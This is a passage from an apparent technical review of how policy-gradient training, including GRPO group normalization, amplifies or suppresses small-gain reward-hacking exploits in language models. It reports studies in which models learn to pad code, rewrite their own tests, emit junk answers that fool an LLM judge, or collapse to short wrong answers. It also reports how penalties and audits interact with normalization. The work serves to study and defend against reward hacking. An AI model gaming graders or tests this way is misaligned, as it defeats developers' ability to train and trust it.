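An output therefore generally becomes less likely if its reward is below the policy's current average. With exact gradients, that average never falls, so training will not later favor an exploit whose reward is below the initial average, unless the exploit resembles high-reward outputs.

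Shang and colleagues also prove that wrongly rewarded outputs have little effect while they are rare. They imagine training two copies of a policy, one with the correct rewards and one with rewards that are wrong for some set of outputs. Let D be the largest error in the rewards and B the length of the longest feature list, measured as a vector. If the policy initially gives the whole set a probability of at most

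2ε ÷ (D × exp(10B²T)),

then up to training time T the two copies differ by at most ε in the probability they give to any group of outputs. (Training time here is the learning rate times the number of updates.) The gradients are exact, so the rare outputs contribute to every update, and this is not just a matter of failing to sample them. The contribution is small because the softmax function weights each output by its own probability.

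The paper's claim that such errors have a negligible effect on the outcome of training holds only for a short enough run, because the guarantee weakens exponentially with T. If the coding exploit deserved a reward of 0 instead of 0.61, then with B = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the bound on ε would pass 1 after about eight updates, and from then on it would allow the two copies to be completely different. If the exploit started out a thousand times rarer, the guarantee would last for about 15 updates. The two-option formula puts the real delays at 506,000 and 500 million updates. A small gain doesn't make the guarantee last longer, because D measures the error in the exploit's reward, not how far that reward exceeds the reward for honest work. The proposition is good evidence that rarity protects a policy for a while, but a developer could not use it to decide how long a run is safe.

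### When a more common behavior gets in the way

With three or more options, the best one can become less likely before it wins. Mei and colleagues give an example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the policy starts with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, it gets close to the best option within 100 updates. When the first two probabilities are swapped, it moves toward the second-best option and takes more than 7,000 updates to get away from it. Both good options gain probability from the bad one, but the more common one grows faster because it has more weight in each update. In the swapped case, the best option is therefore rare by the time the bad one has nearly gone, and its advantage over the second-best is only 0.1.

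An exploit with a tiny gain is in this position if honest work is common and the policy still has failures to unlearn. Suppose 5% of rollouts produce unusable code that always fails (average reward 0), 0.1% use the exploit (0.61), and the rest are honest (0.60). As training removes the unusable code, nearly all of its probability goes to honest work. Mei and colleagues derive a condition for three options, under which the exploit has passed its lowest point once it is 0.60 ÷ (2 × 0.01) = 30 times as common as the unusable code. At the start it is 50 times rarer. In an approximate solution of the update equations, the exploit falls to about one rollout in 400,000 and takes roughly half a billion updates in total to reach one half, compared with 506,000 with no unusable code. While the exploit is this rare, the delay grows as 1/(Δp0)², so halving either the gain or the starting probability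 quadruples the delay.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies the case with no gain, where an automatic checker gives correct answers and hacks the same reward. It derives how the share of hacks among accepted answers changes under exact gradients. If there is one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, each with its own logit, the equation implies that the hacks' share grows if it is above one half and shrinks if it is below, so the more common behavior wins. Hacks affect the gradient more as their share increases, so growth can lead to further growth. A tiny gain changes which behavior eventually wins, but it may have little other effect for a long time.

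Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long. Their theorem covers a best output, a "mediocre" output with somewhat lower reward, and a group of bad outputs. The policy starts with most of its probability on the mediocre output and very little on the best one. If training uses these rewards, the time to get close to the best output grows at least as fast as p0^(−14/13), where p0 is the best output's starting probability. If the mediocre output instead gets the lowest reward, the time grows no faster than 1/p0. The same mathematics applies when the highest-reward output is an exploit and the mediocre one is honest work, although Shang and colleagues had in mind a best output that is desirable.

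The two exponents are close enough that, ignoring constants, the resulting delays differ by a factor of only 1.7 when p0 is one in a thousand and 2.9 when it is one in a million. But the theorem gives a minimum delay, and the unusable-code example shows that the actual delay can be much longer.

These results assume fixed features, exact gradients and a single task, which Shang and colleagues state as simplifications. The main theorem also assumes that outputs share no features. This is doubtful for the unusable-code example, because exploits must be usable code too, so a model that learns to avoid syntax errors probably makes both its honest solutions and its exploits more reliable. In a further analysis, Shang and colleagues find that the mediocre output need not block the best one if their features are similar, and blocks it even more if their features point in opposite directions. An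 exploit that closely resembles honest work should therefore be delayed less than one that requires a very different kind of output.

The group also looked for the effect in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B. Each prompt asked for a response that met two constraints, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 only if the response met both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. In other cases, the model learned both quickly with partial credit. Meeting the second constraint added another 0.5, so the experiment shows that a common behavior can hold back a rare one with a large gain, but it doesn't measure the delay for a small gain.

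Delays can be even longer when decisions are made in sequence. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a chain of decisions in which the best action at one point becomes less likely until the policy has learned what to do at other points. An exploit that earns reward only when a later step succeeds could be delayed in the same way.

### Tasks on which all outputs earn about the same

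When a model trains on many tasks at once, some tasks contribute more to the gradient than others. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove that a task's exact gradient shrinks toward zero as the standard deviation of its rewards does. The upper bound on the gradient's size is proportional to the standard deviation to the power 2/3. The gradient is therefore small when the policy's outputs all earn similar rewards, whether those rewards are high or low.

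This affects some small gains more than others. For the padding exploit, which adds 0.01 to a graded score every time, the standard deviation at p0 = 0.001 is about 0.0003, so the task has almost no influence on training. For the coding exploit, where each rollout passes or fails, the standard deviation is about 0.49. That task has a strong gradient, but nearly all of it pushes toward passing by any method, and the part that favors the exploit is as small as before.

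Razin and colleagues tested the idea on seven text-generation datasets with GPT-2 and T5-base, two small, old models. Three datasets had many tasks on which the untrained model's outputs all earned about the same low reward. On two of these, the spread of rewards before training correlated with how much reinforcement learning changed the average reward, with coefficients of 0.48 and 0.46. When the models were fine-tuned on correct examples instead, the correlations were 0.05 and 0.16.

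Poor exploration might explain those results, so the researchers also trained small classifiers, for which they could compute the gradient exactly. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time on examples with little spread in reward, while fine-tuning on the correct labels reached it quickly. In a simplified model, they prove that the time needed grows at least as fast as one over the squared standard deviation. If the right answer earns 1 and every other answer −1, as in the classifier experiments, the squared standard deviation is 4p(1 − p). The delay is then of order 1/p0, which agrees with the two-option formula.

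Raising the learning rate did not solve the problem in their language-model experiments, because it enlarges the contribution of every task and leaves the neglected ones just as far behind. Some newer algorithms divide by the spread of rewards on each task, which changes this. A short round of fine-tuning on examples helped. On one dataset, fine-tuning on examples for 1% of the tasks, with 40% of the usual steps, was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on examples of an exploit would also speed up learning it, which may be part of why a few cheating examples had such a large effect in Countdown-Code.

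### The growth law in real training runs

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested a prediction much like 1/(2ηΔp0) on a language model. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with another language model judging the answers. Such judges sometimes accept junk answers, like a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The policy almost never produced these answers by itself, so the researchers first fine-tuned it to produce them. Before each run, they measured how often the policy produced each of 14 kinds of junk and how often the judge accepted it. They defined an exploit's exposure as the product of these two rates and the number of rollouts per step.

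The policy learned an exploit in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first exploit it learned was the one with the highest exposure, but in only six was this also the one the judge accepted most often. The step at which the policy learned it was almost inversely proportional to its exposure, with a slope of −1.03 on logarithmic scales. The two-option formula predicts a slope of −1 for both the gain and the starting probability.

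Lyu and colleagues reasoned that an exploit would take hold after a roughly fixed number of rewarded examples, and they counted between 234 and 804. The two-option case behaves similarly. With one rollout per update and a gain of 0.01, the policy produces about 4,000 exploits as its exploit rate rises from 0.1% to 50%, and about 2,800 if it starts from 1%, even though starting from 0.1% takes almost ten times as many updates.

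Exposure is calculated from how often the judge accepts an exploit, whereas the formula uses how much more the exploit earns than the alternative. In one run, the researchers blocked the leading exploit. Based on exposure, a fake system message should have taken over, but the judge accepted it only 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the policy's answers in general. Use of the message stayed flat for all 300 steps, and an exploit with lower exposure but a larger gain took over instead. This is only one run, but it comes closer than the others to showing what happens to an exploit with a small gain.

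Four other runs began with two planted exploits, one more common and the other more often accepted. The common one took hold first every time. In three runs the rarer exploit replaced it by the end, as the theory predicts when the rarer option is better. In the fourth, the rarer exploit had disappeared from the policy's outputs by then, and the common one stayed.

These results support the growth law for one small model over short runs, mostly with large gains. The law also assumes that Δ is constant, which is seldom true. In Deng and colleagues' LeetCode experiments, runs that put easy problems first began hacking earlier than many others. The researchers suggest that this ordering leaves the hard problems for late in training, where few correct solutions compete with the exploit. The exploit's gain would then rise as honest attempts fail more often. Using a simulator fitted to earlier runs,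 they chose four other orderings, which delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average compared with four standard ones. An exploit that gains one percentage point on average over a whole dataset may gain far more while the model is training on the hardest problems.

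## When noise hides a small gain

With exact gradients, even a tiny gain pushes the policy in the same direction at every update. Real updates depend on sampled rollouts, and in the coding example each rollout either passes or fails. To show that the exploit passes 61% of the time and honest work only 60%, a researcher would need about 37,500 rollouts of each kind. (That sample gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none.) If one rollout in a thousand uses the exploit, about 19,000 exploit rollouts would be enough, because the honest rollouts would be so numerous that they determine the honest pass rate almost exactly. But the policy would have to produce about 19 million rollouts to include that many exploits, which is more than 300 times as many rollouts as in an average LeetCode run by Deng and colleagues.

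The algorithm updates the policy after every batch, even when the evidence is too weak to distinguish a real gain from noise. A gain too small to detect can therefore still influence the policy, but noise can too, and it often has more effect.

### A biased random walk

In the two-way choice between the exploit and honest work, the logit gap is the exploit's logit minus the logit of honest work. Suppose each update uses one rollout. A sampled exploit raises the gap if it passes and lowers it if it fails, while honest rollouts hardly move it as long as the exploit is rare. The gap follows a random walk with a slight upward bias because the exploit passes a little more often than honest work.

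Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, derives both parts of this walk for a version of the algorithm that runs in continuous time. With two options, the bias (or drift) is the same as without noise, so over t rollouts it moves the gap by

2ηΔp(1 − p)t,

while the noise has a standard deviation of

2ησ√(p(1 − p)t).

Here σ² is the variance of a single reward, which is 0.24 for a pass rate of 60%. Both expressions treat the exploit's probability p as fixed. The drift grows in proportion to t and the noise only in proportion to its square root, so the drift eventually catches up. The two are equal when

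t ≈ σ² ÷ (Δ²p(1 − p)).

For the coding exploit, this is about 2.4 million rollouts. About 2,400 of them use the exploit. At a pass rate of 61%, about 1,464 of those pass, 24 more than at 60%. Chance alone typically changes the number of passes by about 24 too.

The learning rate η does not appear in this formula because it scales the drift and the noise equally. But by the time the two are equal, each has moved the gap by about 2ησ²/Δ, which is 4.8 units at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.05 units at 0.001.

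A change of 4.8 units multiplies or divides the odds of the exploit by about 120, so noise could have taken the exploit from one rollout in a thousand to one in nine, or to one in 120,000. Because p does not stay fixed in that case, 2.4 million is not a reliable forecast at the higher learning rate. The noise typically reaches one unit after about 100,000 rollouts, when the drift has contributed just 0.2. The noise-free formula predicted that the exploit would take 506,000 updates to reach a probability of one half, but an individual run at this learning rate could differ greatly from that prediction.

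At a learning rate of 0.001, the noise has changed the exploit's probability by only about 5% when the drift's effect becomes as large. The approximation is good, and the noise-free formula should describe most runs fairly well, but the probability takes about 50 million updates to reach one half.

In a run of 59,000 rollouts, the drift has little effect at either learning rate. The policy uses the exploit about 59 times, and the higher pass rate adds 0.6 passes on average, while chance typically shifts the number of passes by 3.8. The exploit ends the run rarer than it began about 44% of the time, compared with 50% for an exploit that gains nothing.

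All of this depends on the gain being a slightly better chance of a large reward. The padding exploit adds 0.01 every time, so each padded rollout has a positive advantage, and the drift catches up with the noise after about 1,000 rollouts, when the policy has produced its first padded program or so. The exploit that always passes on one flawed task in forty is similarly easy to learn on that task. Real graded scores usually vary, however, and this brings the noise back. If they had a standard deviation of 0.2, the padding exploit would need about 400,000 rollouts. (Larger batches also change how much noise each update contains, which a later section covers.)

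### What the theorems say about two options

For a long time, theorists could prove that this kind of training finds the best option only if the learning rate shrank over time or the algorithm had some other means of controlling noise. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, proved that a constant learning rate is enough. As long as no two options have the same average reward, the policy converges to the best one with probability 1. Their proof uses the learning rate

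η = Δ² ÷ (40K^(3/2)R³),

where K is the number of options, all rewards lie between −R and R, and Δ is the smallest difference between any two average rewards. Noise does not prevent convergence because it fades by itself. Once one option has nearly all the probability, sampling it hardly changes the logits, and the policy rarely samples anything else.

With two options, R = 1 and Δ = 0.01, the formula gives a learning rate of about 0.0000009. At that rate, the coding exploit would take about 57 billion updates to reach one half, even without noise.

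The proof in *Small steps no more*, which covers every constant learning rate, makes the same assumption about average rewards. The paper's simulations show how long convergence can take. They used four options with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. At learning rates of 1 and 10, all ten runs converged quickly. At a learning rate of 100, one of the ten runs was still far from the best option after a million steps, and at 1,000, three were. These runs had put almost all their probability on a worse option. The problem was an easy one, because the best option's lead of 0.15 was larger than the standard deviation of the noise.

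For a training run of limited length, a more useful measure is regret, the total reward the policy loses compared with always choosing the best option. Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, found that with two options, regret depends sharply on whether the learning rate is above or below the gain. They assume that the options start out equally likely and that rewards lie between −1 and 1.

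- If η is slightly below Δ (precisely, if ηC < Δ, where C depends on η and is at most e^(2η)), the regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps T, whatever the two reward distributions are.
- If η is above ½ ln(1 + 2Δ/(1 − Δ)), which is close to Δ when Δ is small, there is a problem on which the regret grows at least roughly as fast as T^(1 − Δ/η). In that problem, the better option pays +1 or −1 at random, with an average of Δ, and the other always pays exactly 0.

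With Δ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the exponent in the hard problem is 0.9, so the policy loses reward at nearly a constant rate. The proof relies on an unlucky start, in which a string of losses makes the better option so rare that the policy will probably not sample it again before the run ends.

The odds against the better option help explain why there is a threshold. These odds are multiplied by 2.7 when the logit gap falls by one unit and divided by 2.7 when it rises by one. If both changes are equally likely, the odds increase on average. Noise therefore raises the average odds, while drift lowers them. Drift has the stronger effect when the learning rate η is below Δ/σ². For the coding exploit, this boundary is about 0.042, so a learning rate of 0.1 is above it and 0.001 is below it.

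Baudry and colleagues also simulated 10,000 runs at each of four learning rates. Both options paid +1 or −1, with an average of 0.1 for the better option and 0 for the other. They counted a run as a failure if it lost more reward than choosing at random would have.

| Learning rate | Failed runs after 5,000 steps | Failed runs after 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Δ/2 | 0.7% | 0.06% |
| Δ | 2.3% | 0.5% |
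| 2Δ | 7.6% | 3.6% |
| 5Δ | 19.9% | 15.5% |

Making the run four times as long removed more than 90% of the failures at the lowest learning rate but less than 25% at the highest. Failures did not jump suddenly at η = Δ, which suggests that the boundary matters less in a run of moderate length than the theorem might imply. In a similar experiment with ten options, most runs had either found the best option or hardly used it.

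A developer would have to know an exploit's gain to keep the learning rate below the threshold, and nobody knows the gain from an exploit they have not noticed. Any learning rate is likely to be below the threshold for some exploits and above it for others.

### Two near-equal options among many

With many options, noise can be a problem at much lower learning rates. Lattimore gives a case where the best option pays Δ more than the second-best, and all the others pay 1 less than the best. Only the top two have random rewards, and all options start out equally likely. The number of options k must be at least a constant times log(n/Δ), where n is the length of the run. Lattimore proves that if the learning rate is between a constant times Δ² and another constant divided by k, the expected regret is proportional to nΔ. At these learning rates, there is a fixed chance that the policy favors the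 second-best option, or at least never clearly prefers the best one, for the entire run.

This happens because training has to remove the bad options while it is choosing between the good ones. Both good options gain probability, and chance puts one of them slightly ahead. The more common one then gets larger updates, so its lead grows, just as a common behavior outgrows a rare one without noise. Lattimore approximates the lead of the better option, measured as a logit gap, by a normal distribution with

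mean 2(e^(s/2) − 1)Δ and variance η(e^s − 1),

where s measures how far this phase of training has progressed. The mean and the standard deviation soon grow at the same exponential rate, so the drift never catches up with the noise as it does with two options. Their ratio approaches 2Δ/√η, and noise dominates if η is much larger than Δ².

With Δ = 0.01, this approximation gives the better option about a 53% chance of getting ahead at a learning rate of 0.1, 74% at 0.001, and 98% at 0.0001 (Δ²). Lattimore writes that the algorithm "picks a winner" at random when the learning rate is too high.

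The result applies most directly to two behaviors that are about equally common. For example, a policy might have two ways of formatting its programs, one of which scores slightly higher because of a flaw in the grader. An exploit that starts at one in a thousand is much rarer than honest work, so it would probably lose out even without noise. Lattimore also suspects that three options are not enough to produce the effect, and simulations with three options support this. This gives little reassurance about language models, which have an enormous number of possible outputs, many of them bad.

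Lattimore proved the lower limit of Δ² only for continuous time. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, covers the usual step-by-step algorithm and proves that the regret grows slowly if

η ≤ Δ² ÷ (120 × Δmax × ln(nk)),

where Δmax is the difference between the best and worst options. It would be peculiar, Lattimore remarks, if the step-by-step algorithm could do without the square. For ten options, Δ = 0.01, Δmax = 1 and a million rollouts, the learning rate could be at most about 0.00000005. No logit could then change by more than about 0.05 in the whole run. A learning rate that is low enough for this guarantee is therefore too low for the policy to learn much of anything in that time.

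Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove that the regret is logarithmic for any learning rate below 2Δ/(Kσ²), which is proportional to Δ rather than Δ². Their bound also contains a constant that grows exponentially with the number of options. With ten options, Δ = 0.01, a largest difference of 1 and a reward variance of 1, the constant exceeds 10²⁰. Their result is compatible with Lattimore's, though it seems to contradict it, because Lattimore's case requires enough options to make such a constant larger than the length of the run. The constant is much less of a problem with two options. Jia and Ouyang also have a version for the step-by-step algorithm, which covers the coding exploit at any learning rate up to 0.0025.

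### Why a policy can converge eventually and still be wrong for the whole run

A policy that is certain to find the best option eventually may still fail to find it in any run that a developer could afford. *Small steps no more* shows why both are possible. Suppose a policy has settled on honest work although the exploit earns slightly more reward. Its probability of doing anything else at step t can fall no faster than in proportion to 1/t. The sum of 1/t over unlimited steps is infinite, so the policy never stops trying alternatives. Given unlimited trials, the drift outweighs the noise and the policy learns the exploit.

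But the sum grows only logarithmically. If the probability of an alternative falls like 1/t, the policy tries it about as many times between steps 1,000 and 10,000 as between steps 1 million and 10 million. A run that goes wrong early may therefore need many times more steps to have a good chance of recovering. In the simulations of *Small steps no more*, one run at a learning rate of 100 made almost no progress for a long time and then recovered.

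Average results can hide this too. Jia and Ouyang point out that convergence with probability 1 does not imply logarithmic regret, because rare runs may stay wrong for so long that they dominate the average regret. A developer usually trains only one model or a handful, so their results may differ from the average.

### Buried exploits and entrenched habits

Noise can keep a profitable exploit out of a trained policy, and it can also make a worthless one common. The random walk gives a rough idea of how likely each is with two options. The drift per rollout and the variance per rollout are both proportional to p(1 − p), so rarity slows the walk down but leaves the ratio between them unchanged. From the standard formula for a biased random walk, the chance that an exploit with a starting probability of 0.001 reaches one half before it falls to one in a million is

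1 ÷ (1 + exp(−6.9Δ/(ησ²))).

| Gain Δ | Chance at η = 0.1 | Chance at η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 0.001 | 57% | nearly 100% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −0.001 | 43% | nearly 0% |
| −0.01 | 5% | nearly 0% |

At the higher learning rate, a gain of 0.01 is still a considerable advantage if the run is long enough. A gain of 0.001 is hardly better than none, and an exploit that loses 0.001 takes over nearly as often as one that gains 0.001. The lower learning rate makes the outcome nearly certain, but reaching one half takes about 50 million updates for a gain of 0.01 and 500 million for a gain of 0.001.

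Even the exploit with a 95% chance may become very rare for a while. At a learning rate of 0.1, its probability has a 37% chance of falling to one in ten thousand before it reaches one half. The policy then samples the exploit a tenth as often as at the start, and the walk slows down accordingly. If training ends during this period, the policy will almost never use the exploit, although using it would have earned more reward.

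The same slowing makes a habit hard to reverse once the policy almost always follows it, because the policy then rarely samples the alternative. While the policy still has worse outputs to unlearn, the average update also favors the more common of two equally good behaviors, as it did with hacks and correct answers that earned the same reward. Mei, Zhong and colleagues call this effect "self-reinforcing". Noise can make one of the behaviors more common to begin with.

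A developer who sees a behavior become more common during training cannot conclude that it earned more reward. Suppose a policy has a hundred unrelated quirks, each with a starting probability of one in a thousand and no effect on the pass rate. After 59,000 rollouts at a learning rate of 0.1, the quirk that grew most by chance would typically be six or seven times as common as at the start. Repeating the run with other seeds would help, since a real gain pushes in the same direction every time. But a gain of 0.01 makes the exploit more common in only 56% of runs of that length, so it would take several hundred repetitions to distinguish this from the 50% expected by chance.

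Experiments on language models offer only indirect evidence that noise can hide a small gain. A random walk would produce the variation between seeds in Deng and colleagues' LeetCode runs, but the exploits in those runs had large gains. In the one run by Lyu and colleagues where the better of two planted exploits vanished, the cause could have been bad luck or the ordinary advantage of the more common exploit.

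In population genetics, too, chance often eliminates a small advantage. A new mutation that gives its carriers a small reproductive advantage s spreads through a large population with a probability of only about 2s, so a mutation with a 1% advantage dies out about 98% of the time. A neutral mutation occasionally spreads by luck. The figure of 2s does not carry over to training, because a mutation that dies out is gone unless it arises again, whereas a softmax policy never gives an output a probability of exactly zero. The strength of chance also depends on population size in genetics, but on the learning rate and the variance of the rewards in training. Selection also works differently on rare types. Under the replicator equation, the standard equation for selection, a type with a given advantage grows at the same relative rate however rare it is. According to *Demonstrating Generalization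 Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), natural gradient ascent reproduces this equation, while ordinary softmax gradient ascent only resembles it. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) finds that the natural policy gradient with random rewards also has a mutation-like effect, proportional to the square of the learning rate, that pushes the probabilities of very rare options away from zero.

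The theorems on noise all concern bandits, where a policy chooses repeatedly among fixed options on a single task, and each option has its own logit and a fixed average reward. A language model's outputs share weights, so if an exploit works on many tasks, its successes on one can make it more likely on the others. The gain may then outweigh the noise much sooner than it would on any one task. But shared weights also add noise that bandit models leave out, because updates from unrelated tasks can make the exploit more or less likely. The learning rates in the theorems, like the noise-free update counts, therefore don't carry over to a language model. Training programs for language models also rescale rewards and limit the size of updates, which can change how strongly a small gain affects training.

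## How training algorithms enlarge or shrink small gains

In the update rule used so far, a gain of 0.01 produces an update toward the exploit one fortieth as large as a gain of 0.4 would. Training programs for language models seldom use the raw advantage. Some divide it by the spread of the rewards, most pass the update through an optimizer that rescales it, and many limit how far the policy can move. These steps can make the effect of a 0.01 gain hundreds of times larger or reduce it to almost nothing.

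### Dividing by the spread of the rewards

Many developers use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The policy attempts each task several times, and the program compares the attempts within this group. Rollout i, with reward rᵢ, gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) ÷ std(r),

where std(r) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dividing by it is called group normalization.

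Suppose seven rollouts score 0.50 and an eighth, with padded code, scores 0.51. The mean is 0.50125, so the padded rollout is only 0.00875 above it. But the standard deviation is just 0.0033, and dividing by it gives an advantage of +2.65. Each of the other seven gets −0.38. If the seven had scored 0 and the eighth 1, all the advantages would be exactly the same. (Some programs use a slightly different formula for the standard deviation, which gives +2.47.)

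*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that in a group of two, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. The comparison then resembles the maximizer's ranking, where a lead of 0.0000001 counts as much as a lead of 0.4.

The same bonus has little effect when other reward differences in the group are large. Suppose four rollouts pass and earn 1, four fail and earn 0, and one of the passing rollouts gets an extra 0.01 for padding. The standard deviation is now about 0.5. The padded rollout has an advantage of +1.015 and the other passing ones +0.995, so the bonus adds only about 0.02.

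### A steady bonus and a slightly better chance

Normalization treats the padding exploit, which adds 0.01 every time, very differently from the coding exploit, which raises the pass rate from 60% to 61%. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that when every rollout earns 1 or 0, the GRPO update for a task is

σ × (average direction of the passing rollouts − average direction of the failing ones).

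A rollout's direction is the change in the weights that makes that rollout more likely, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If k of G rollouts pass, σ = √(k(G − k)) ÷ G, which is at most 0.5. An exploit that passes slightly more often barely changes σ. Its passes get the same reward as any others, and dividing by σ enlarges random differences between rollouts as much as it enlarges the effect of the exploit's higher pass rate.

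The table uses the two-option formula to show how much this matters. It assumes exact averages, a learning rate of 0.1, groups of eight and a starting probability of 0.001.

| Exploit with a gain of 0.01 | Updates to one half, raw advantages | Updates to one half, group normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.01 to a constant score | 506,000 | about 1,900 |
| Raises the pass rate from 60% to 61% | 506,000 | about 270,000 |

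The figure of 1,900 would be the same for a bonus of 0.1 or 0.0001, but it depends on the honest scores being identical. If they had a standard deviation of 0.2, normalization would multiply the bonus by only about five.

Training can enlarge a small bonus on top of a pass/fail reward in some groups of rollouts and shrink it in others during the same run. When all eight rollouts in a group pass or all eight fail, their rewards differ only by the bonus, and normalization magnifies it fully. At a pass rate of 60%, this happens in fewer than 2% of groups, but Bay and Yearick estimate from recorded solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight would all pass or all fail. If a rare bonus of 0.01 were available on every problem, its average effect on the advantage would be above 1, more than a hundred times its original size.

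### Small bonuses that took over training

Image generators provided an early example. A reward model, a network trained to score outputs, often gives nearly equal scores to several images generated from one prompt. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that GRPO divides the gradient by the standard deviation of these scores, so trivial differences produce large updates, an effect the paper calls "illusory advantage". In its experiments, the scores kept rising while the images got worse, with oversaturated colors under one reward model and unnaturally dark pictures under another.

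To fix this, they had a model compare the images in pairs and used each image's share of wins as its reward. This spread the rewards between 0 and 1 and substantially reduced the hacking. But the change also replaced the model that judged the images, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of normalization. The method also wouldn't stop every small exploit. If the new judge slightly but consistently preferred dark images, a dark image would win all its comparisons with lighter ones.

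Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, isolated the effect of normalization. Wang trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, mainly on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation. The model received a reward of 10 for completing a task within 50 steps and 0 for failing. At each step it also predicted its next observation, and it received a small bonus if its prediction scored higher than the previous step's. Bonuses could total at most 0.1 per attempt, or 1% of the reward for success.

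In a group where every attempt fails, attempt i earns Rᵢ = C + λsᵢ − pᵢ. C is the reward they all share, λ is the bonus coefficient, sᵢ is the total improvement in prediction, and pᵢ is a small penalty for invalid actions. If the bonuses account for most of the spread, λ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage and cancels:

Aᵢ ≈ (sᵢ − mean(s)) ÷ std(s).

Shrinking the bonus therefore does not shrink the update until the spread approaches the constant that the program adds to avoid dividing by zero, which was 0.000001 in these runs.

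Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages in failing groups were 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, with no trend, and success fell to 1% or less in all three runs. These advantages can exceed 2.65 because the program normalized across all the individual steps in a group, up to 200 of them. Models of every size ended up predicting their observations perfectly, using all 50 steps and never completing a task. As successes became rarer, only the bonus differed in more of the groups, which reduced success further.

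With the 4-billion-parameter model, ordinary GRPO reached a success rate of 49.5% without the bonus and 1.0% with it. When Wang kept the bonus but stopped dividing by the standard deviation, the success rate was 51.6%. Keeping the division but leaving out groups where every attempt failed gave 39.6%. Removing the division only helped if it was done from the start. In one run, Wang removed it 70 steps after success had reached zero, and the policy did not recover.

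The sweep over coefficients is weaker evidence for the cancellation than it looks. The penalty for an invalid action was 0.1, ten times the smallest coefficient, so it may have supplied much of the spread in the run with that coefficient. Wang acknowledges that the sweep cannot separate the effects of the penalty and the bonus, but notes that runs with the same penalty and no bonus never collapsed. The comparison with and without normalization doesn't have this problem, though most variants were run only once.

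These policies gave up a reward of 10 on about half their attempts for a bonus of at most 0.1, which a perfect maximizer would not do. Normalization compares rollouts only within a group, so in groups where no rollout succeeded, the reward for success did not affect the update. An exploit can therefore become dominant even if it lowers total reward across all tasks.

*The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (Yu, 2026) reports the same kind of collapse with a length penalty. A correct answer to a grade-school mathematics problem scored 1 and a wrong one 0, minus up to 0.3 for longer responses, so the shortest wrong answers scored higher than other wrong answers. Yu calculates that in a typical failing group, normalization turned reward differences of about ±0.12 into advantages of ±1.4, which Yu calls "phantom advantages". A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model began with 71.5% of answers correct.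 After 40 steps of GRPO, it averaged 8.0% over four runs, and its responses had shrunk to between 3 and 18 tokens. A maximum penalty of 0.1 also led to collapse. Without normalization, the model ended at 71.8% in a single run. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on harder problems ended at 0% with normalization and 67.5% without it.

An earlier paper, *EFRame* (2025), had warned that rewards for length or format dominate when all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong. Some training programs discard such groups, but Yu shows that this safeguard depends on which scores the program compares. If it compares total scores, the length penalty makes them differ, and the failing groups stay in. In one standard training program, checking total scores led to 16.0% accuracy, while checking only correctness led to 76.3%.

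Magnified bonuses did not always do damage. When Yu favored the longest wrong answers, or wrong answers in the expected format, accuracy stayed near 74%. Yu suggests that a shortcut is most destructive when it removes the answer itself, as extreme brevity does. Yu ran each of these variants only once, for 40 steps, so the results show only that accuracy did not collapse quickly.

### Why a larger fine may not help

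Normalization also cancels the size of penalties. An expected-utility maximizer that faces a check on one exploit in four can be deterred by a fine four times as large. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, show why this fails with group normalization. In a group of K rollouts, no advantage can fall below

−(K − 1) ÷ √K.

With 16 rollouts, an advantage cannot fall below −3.75. As the penalty on one caught hack grows without limit, that hack's advantage approaches −3.75, and the advantage of every other rollout in the group, including any hacks that the check missed, approaches +0.25.

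The researchers tested this on Countdown-Code, the arithmetic game in which a model can rewrite its own test. They checked 28% of the solutions that passed and increased the penalty to make up for the unchecked ones. Hacking fell below 1% in all three runs without normalization, but was still at 19% late in training in the one run with it. On LeetCode problems, where they checked whole groups and used normalization, a penalty of 0.25 suppressed hacking just as a penalty of 2.5 had, though the smaller penalty was also tested in only one run.

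Which hacks the researchers caught mattered more. A hack that is the only passing rollout among 16 has an advantage of +3.75, compared with +0.97 if eight rollouts pass. They therefore checked the groups with the fewest passes first, which nearly eliminated hacking on LeetCode within about ten steps. Checking groups in random order, with the same penalty and budget rule, left hacking at 36% to 52%.

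### The case for normalizing, and Dr. GRPO

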